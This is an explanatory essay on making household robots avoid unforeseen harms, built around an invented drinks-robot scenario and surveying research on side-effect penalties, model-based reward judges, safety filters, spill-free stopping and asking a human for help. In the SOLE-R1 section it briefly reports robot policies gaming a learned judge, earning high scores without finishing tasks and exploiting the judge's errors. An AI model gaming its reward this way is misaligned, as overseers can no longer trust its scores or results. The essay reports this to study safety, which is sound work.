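Suppose one of the drinks robot's extra goals is to water the plants from the glass pitcher, with success worth 10 points. If the robot waits, it can still earn all 10. If it drives past the lamp, the pitcher breaks 30% of the time and the expected value drops to 7, so the penalty is 3λ. The detour leaves the value at about 10. Driving past the lamp saves time worth 2 points, so the detour is the better choice whenever λ is above about 0.67, even though nobody has told the robot that broken glass is bad.

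Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a related measure in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. They compare the states the robot can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing, and penalise only the losses. For example, breaking a pitcher puts every state with an intact pitcher out of reach. In small grid games, both methods kept agents from pushing a box into a corner, which the agents trained by Leike and colleagues had done. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tested the first method in larger grid worlds, using one randomly generated extra goal.

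A kitchen is much harder. Useful work there also makes permanent changes, such as turning water and leaves into tea, and a robot with a high λ may do nothing. The extra goals have to depend on the pitcher in some way. The robot also needs a model that predicts the fall, so it must already understand what the cord will do. The tablecloth accident is harder still, because putting the mug on the cloth doesn't reduce what the robot can do. It could pick the mug up again at any time until the toddler pulled the cloth.

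### Rewards from a model that watches the robot

A person watching a video of the drinks robot would notice the broken pitcher without a rule about it, and a model that handles images and text might detect it too. SOLE-R1, the judge built by Schroeder and colleagues, already replaces a hand-written reward. It receives the first frame of the video, the most recent frames and the written goal, describes what has changed, and scores progress from −100 to 100. The code cuts off extreme scores, rescales the rest and uses the result as the reward.

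Robots learned far more tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge than with other judges, partly because SOLE-R1 had trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones. When the researchers left the failed attempts out of its training, robots more often found ways to earn high scores without finishing the task.

The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit for scenes that only looked close to the goal. A pitcher's fall is brief, and if it happens behind the robot, the robot's own camera never shows it. Training would then favour routes where objects break outside the camera's view. Judging danger before anything has happened is even harder, and the image scores used to train ShieldVLA were little better than guesses just before contact.

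Schroeder and colleagues write that SOLE-R1 "is not a substitute for robot safety mechanisms". They call for external constraints, monitoring and validation on physical robots, because policies can still exploit the model's errors in unfamiliar conditions. Designers could add "without damaging anything" to the written goal instead of listing pitchers and vases, but they would still have to make sure that the camera could see the damage and that the model would recognise it.

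### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes without changing the policy itself. If the action respects a stated limit, the filter passes it on. If not, the filter looks for the closest action that does.

One common design uses a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the robot. Engineers choose h so that it is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then enforces

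rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. Close to it, the robot has to slow down, and at the boundary it can't go any further. A robot that starts on the safe side stays there, provided that h is correct and the motors do what the filter asks.

α determines how early the robot slows down. If h is the distance to the boundary and α is 0.25 per second, the robot can approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only 5 centimetres per second from 20 centimetres away. With an α of 10, it can still approach at 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres away.

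A filter of this kind doesn't need to learn from accidents, and later training of the policy can't erase it. But a person or program has to supply h, which requires information about where the danger is.

### Finding the obstacle automatically

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS that computes the barrier function h from camera images. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the images to identify the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. Other programs find that object in the image, use depth measurements to turn it into a cloud of points, and fit the smallest ellipsoid around them. The value of h is the distance between this ellipsoid and another around the gripper.

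The researchers added AEGIS to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, without retraining it. They ran 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. When the arm could both move and rotate its gripper, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and 68.9% with AEGIS. Task completion also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its own way. AEGIS's filtering calculation took about a third of a millisecond per step.

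On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues note that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, where the policy may behave erratically.

The researchers prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, yet about three runs in ten still ended in a collision. The proof assumes the system has picked the right object and captured its whole shape. In practice, it sometimes chose the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or removed too many points from its outline. The rest of the arm, which the filter ignores, could also hit something. The tests on a real arm appear only as video, without success rates.

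With AEGIS, designers therefore don't have to list milk cartons as hazards, but they still have to decide in advance that the danger is a collision between the gripper and one object. For example, an arm that kept well clear of the pitcher could still pull it over by the cord.

### Filters that read the scene

Some places are dangerous even though nothing blocks the robot's path, such as a wet floor or the gap between two traffic cones. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, a filter that uses the robot's camera images to infer rules against entering such places.

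The robot starts with only general guidance, such as to follow pedestrians' social norms. A model that handles images and text then writes rules using the four spatial terms "on", "near", "around" and "between". It might mark the floor as safe, but the area around a wet-floor sign and the space between two cones as unsafe. Another program finds these areas in the image and projects them onto a map of 20-centimetre squares. The filter treats a square as safe if at least half of the observations there were safe, and uses the distance to the edge of the safe area as its barrier function.

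In each image, the safe area is what the model has marked as safe, minus what it has marked as unsafe. Anything the model doesn't mark is off limits, including an unknown object on the floor that no rule covers.

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's ordinary controller directed it toward a dangerous place.

| Source of the safety rules | Success on safe tasks | Success on dangerous tasks |
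|---|---|---|
| Correct rules for the scene, supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE, from camera images | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| General rules that a language model wrote in advance | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary hazard list. Rules written without seeing the place caught only obvious cases, such as prominent warning signs, while the same kind of rules written at the scene caught nearly everything. A list that fitted the scene exactly did slightly better, but someone would have to visit each place to write it.

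Ravichandran and colleagues also ran 30 trials with Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe tasks and 13 of 15 dangerous ones. Obstacle avoidance alone prevented none of the dangerous ones. In one of CORE's four failures, the model wrote a rule so strict that it blocked a safe route. The other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. The filter enforced every correct boundary.

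CORE must recognise a danger before the robot enters it. The model took 4.1 seconds on average to write its rules, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers about two metres in that time. In a few simulated runs, the model wrote the correct rule too late. Allowing for such errors, the researchers calculate that at least 90% of trips would be safe, if their estimate of how often the model detects dangers is right.

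The drinks robot could follow a rule against driving between the lamp and the pitcher if the model detected the cord. CORE would not have helped with the tablecloth, because it controls where the robot goes, not where it puts things. Tsai and colleagues describe a filter for robot arms that accounts for the object in the gripper. It restricted the arm's motion differently for a dry sponge and a cup of water, and stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

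### Predicting a spill from images

Spills and breakages are hard to express as distances. Engineers can instead mark the states in which something has already gone wrong and work backwards. They add every state from which all possible actions lead to a marked one, then repeat until there is nothing left to add. The robot must stay out of the whole region. This is reachability analysis, and its central equation is

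V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the best V the robot can reach in one step

where ℓ and V are the safety margin and the worst-moment value from ShieldVLA's training. A filter keeps using V while the robot works. As long as V is positive, the policy is in control. When V reaches zero, a second policy takes over and tries to keep the robot out of trouble.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied this method to a robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm jerks the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will spill even if it slows down straight away. Spilling is hard to describe with equations, so the researchers trained a world model on recordings of successes, random movements and failures. The model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts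 how each action will change it.

People or programs then label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The safety policy practises inside the world model, so it can learn to avoid spilling sweets without spilling any more real ones. It also needs no demonstrations of recovery.

The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. In a simulated task where the arm was allowed to push and tilt objects but not topple them, it avoided failures while leaving fewer tasks unfinished than methods based on constrained Markov decision processes. On the real arm, it corrected a human operator's movements only when they would have caused a spill, and it still worked with bags of a new colour.

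The designers have to foresee the outcome, such as sweets on the table, but not the movements that cause it. For the drinks robot, pictures of a smashed pitcher could replace a list of cords, leads and cables. The recordings must still include enough examples of cords being pulled for the world model to predict what happens next. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

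### When stopping is the dangerous action

Many filters rely on stopping as a last resort. For example, CORE's calculation always has a solution because standing still is always an allowed action. But if a robot is carrying a full mug of hot tea, a sudden stop can spill the tea and scald someone.

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, measured this with a robot arm carrying water in a cylinder 80 millimetres wide. Their controller treats the water as a pendulum whose length depends on the container's shape and the water's depth. Twenty times a second, it plans the next two seconds of braking so that the water's surface tilts by no more than 5 degrees relative to the container. They compared it with a controller that brakes smoothly but ignores the water.

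The results below are for water 100 millimetres deep, at two points of the same movement. The last column is the container's radius multiplied by the tangent of the tilt.

| Where the arm stopped | Controller | Stopping time | Largest tilt | Rise at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | Ignores the liquid | 0.72 s | 21.3° | 16 mm |
| Point 1 | Models the liquid | 0.98 s | 5.3° | 4 mm |
| Point 2 | Ignores the liquid | 0.69 s | 8.3° | 6 mm |
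| Point 2 | Models the liquid | 0.70 s | 5.0° | 3 mm |

With 10 millimetres of space below the rim, only the first of these stops would spill. Tsai and colleagues cite slightly different figures for this experiment, which come from the first version of the paper. Both versions support the same conclusion about the tilt, but the gentler stop takes longer in the later version.

At point 1, the arm was moving at about 0.49 metres per second. If it slowed at a constant rate, the extra 0.26 seconds would add about 6 centimetres to its stopping distance, so the robot would have to detect a person slightly sooner. At point 2, the better stop took almost no extra time.

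The method depends on knowing the container and how full it is. When the researchers deliberately made the pendulum 50% too long, the tilt at point 1 rose to 7.7 degrees. The formula may not fit the shapes of ordinary coffee mugs. The controller also assumes that the arm can move freely in any direction and that all directions are equally dangerous, which would not be true with a child on one side. Hynninen and Kyrki leave these cases to further research.

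Liquids are only one example. Tsai and colleagues point out that dropping an object may hurt someone and that freezing may make a robot lose its balance. A designer who adds a stop button therefore makes an assumption about what the robot will be carrying.

### Recognising the unfamiliar and asking

A robot that can tell when it is unsure whether a cord is caught on something can look from the other side or ask, as a person would. The arm that learned to plug in a USB connector had fewer than half as many unsafe events once its safety critic could also hand over control because it had little training data for a situation.

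Neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so a robot needs a reliable way to decide from its scores when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to do this. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability. Before release, the designers test the model on scenes for which they know the right action, and record 1 minus the probability the model gave to that action.

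Suppose they use 99 scenes and the 90th smallest result is 0.8. The robot then keeps every proposed action with a probability of at least 0.2. If one action remains, the robot does it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For at least 90% of new scenes from the same mix, the right action will be among those it keeps.

If the model gave the low table a probability of 70%, the sideboard 25% and the floor 5%, the drinks robot would ask where to put the tea. If the model gave the low table 97%, the robot would put the mug on the hanging cloth without asking. The guarantee holds on average across familiar kinds of scene, so a confident mistake in a rare scene can fall within the remaining 10%.

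Later work has improved both the questions and the alarms. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac give the language model examples of the reasoning behind safe plans that people chose, so that its uncertainty better matches real ambiguity in the task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues describe a detector that monitors the robot while it moves. It learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when a new run looks too different from them. Nobody has to list the failures, but a dangerous run that looks like a successful one won't raise the alarm. The delivery onto the hanging cloth, for example, may have looked ordinary to the robot's sensors.

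### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked when a learning agent can be sure of avoiding irreparable harm. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The score for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these scores.

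The product matters because small risks accumulate. If the drinks robot avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% on each delivery, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 deliveries without one. Most theory of this kind only requires the average error to shrink towards zero. A robot that made 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 deliveries and 1,000 in its first million would meet that standard, because its error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake could kill someone, the growing total would matter more than the falling rate.

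The first result is that, without further assumptions about the mentor, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one.

Their positive result is an algorithm for which the rate of asking falls towards zero over time, and so does the total extra risk compared with the mentor. It depends on several assumptions:

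- The mentor is always available and answers in time.
- The mentor's way of acting belongs to a family of rules that the agent knows and that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless.
- What the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

Stated precisely, the last assumption is that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x reduces the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. If L were 0.01 per metre, copying what the mentor did 10 centimetres away would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

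The cord is a difficult case for this assumption because a cord looped round the pitcher looks almost the same on camera as one lying next to it, but only the second is safe to drive past. Plaut and colleagues allow distance to depend on any features of the situation, not just position, and the agent doesn't need to know which features matter. But the robot has to be able to sense those features. If it can't sense the difference between hot tea and cold, no measure of distance will separate the two.

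The mentor doesn't have to list any hazards. A parent who never puts hot tea on a hanging cloth protects the toddler without thinking of a rule about cloths. The robot also never observes whether its actions were safe, so it doesn't need a way to detect scalds. But the method's standard is the mentor's own performance, so if the parent would also have put the tea on the low table, the robot will learn to do the same.

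In practice, the robot may not be able to ask in time. The drinks robot can wait in the kitchen for an answer about where to put a mug, but when a child runs in front of it, it needs a safe way to pause before asking. It also needs a household willing to answer questions, especially in the early weeks.

### Careful by default

Some protection works even when the robot has not detected a problem. As of September 2026, a humanoid robot from the US company Agility Robotics lowers itself when a person comes near, so it has less far to fall if it loses power or balance. In an invented example, a 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 90 centimetres releases about 530 joules of energy, compared with about 235 joules if it has already crouched and drops only 40 centimetres.

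Crouching helps whether the fall comes from a loose rug, a software fault or a push. The designers had to foresee that the robot might fall near a person, but not why. The robot must also detect people reliably and have enough room to crouch without hitting anyone. Crouching does not prevent harm unrelated to falling, such as a burn from a hot drink left within a child's reach.

Tsai and colleagues suggest a similar default for memory. Once a robot has a reason to treat something as dangerous, it should keep the restriction until there is evidence to lift it. The paint-stained cloth, for example, would stay off limits until the robot had checked that it was clean. They also want tests to count an unfinished task as safe if the robot ends in a stable state and has harmed nobody. A robot holding a full mug would have to put it down safely before giving up.

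The drinks robot's makers could apply the same idea to tea by programming the robot never to let go of a hot mug until an adult has taken it. That would prevent the tablecloth accident, and also accidents with sloping shelves, sofa arms and low stools that nobody had thought about. The robot would have to recognise adults and treat every mug as hot unless it had evidence otherwise. If people took an average of 30 seconds to reach for their tea, a robot making ten deliveries a day would spend five minutes waiting in total.
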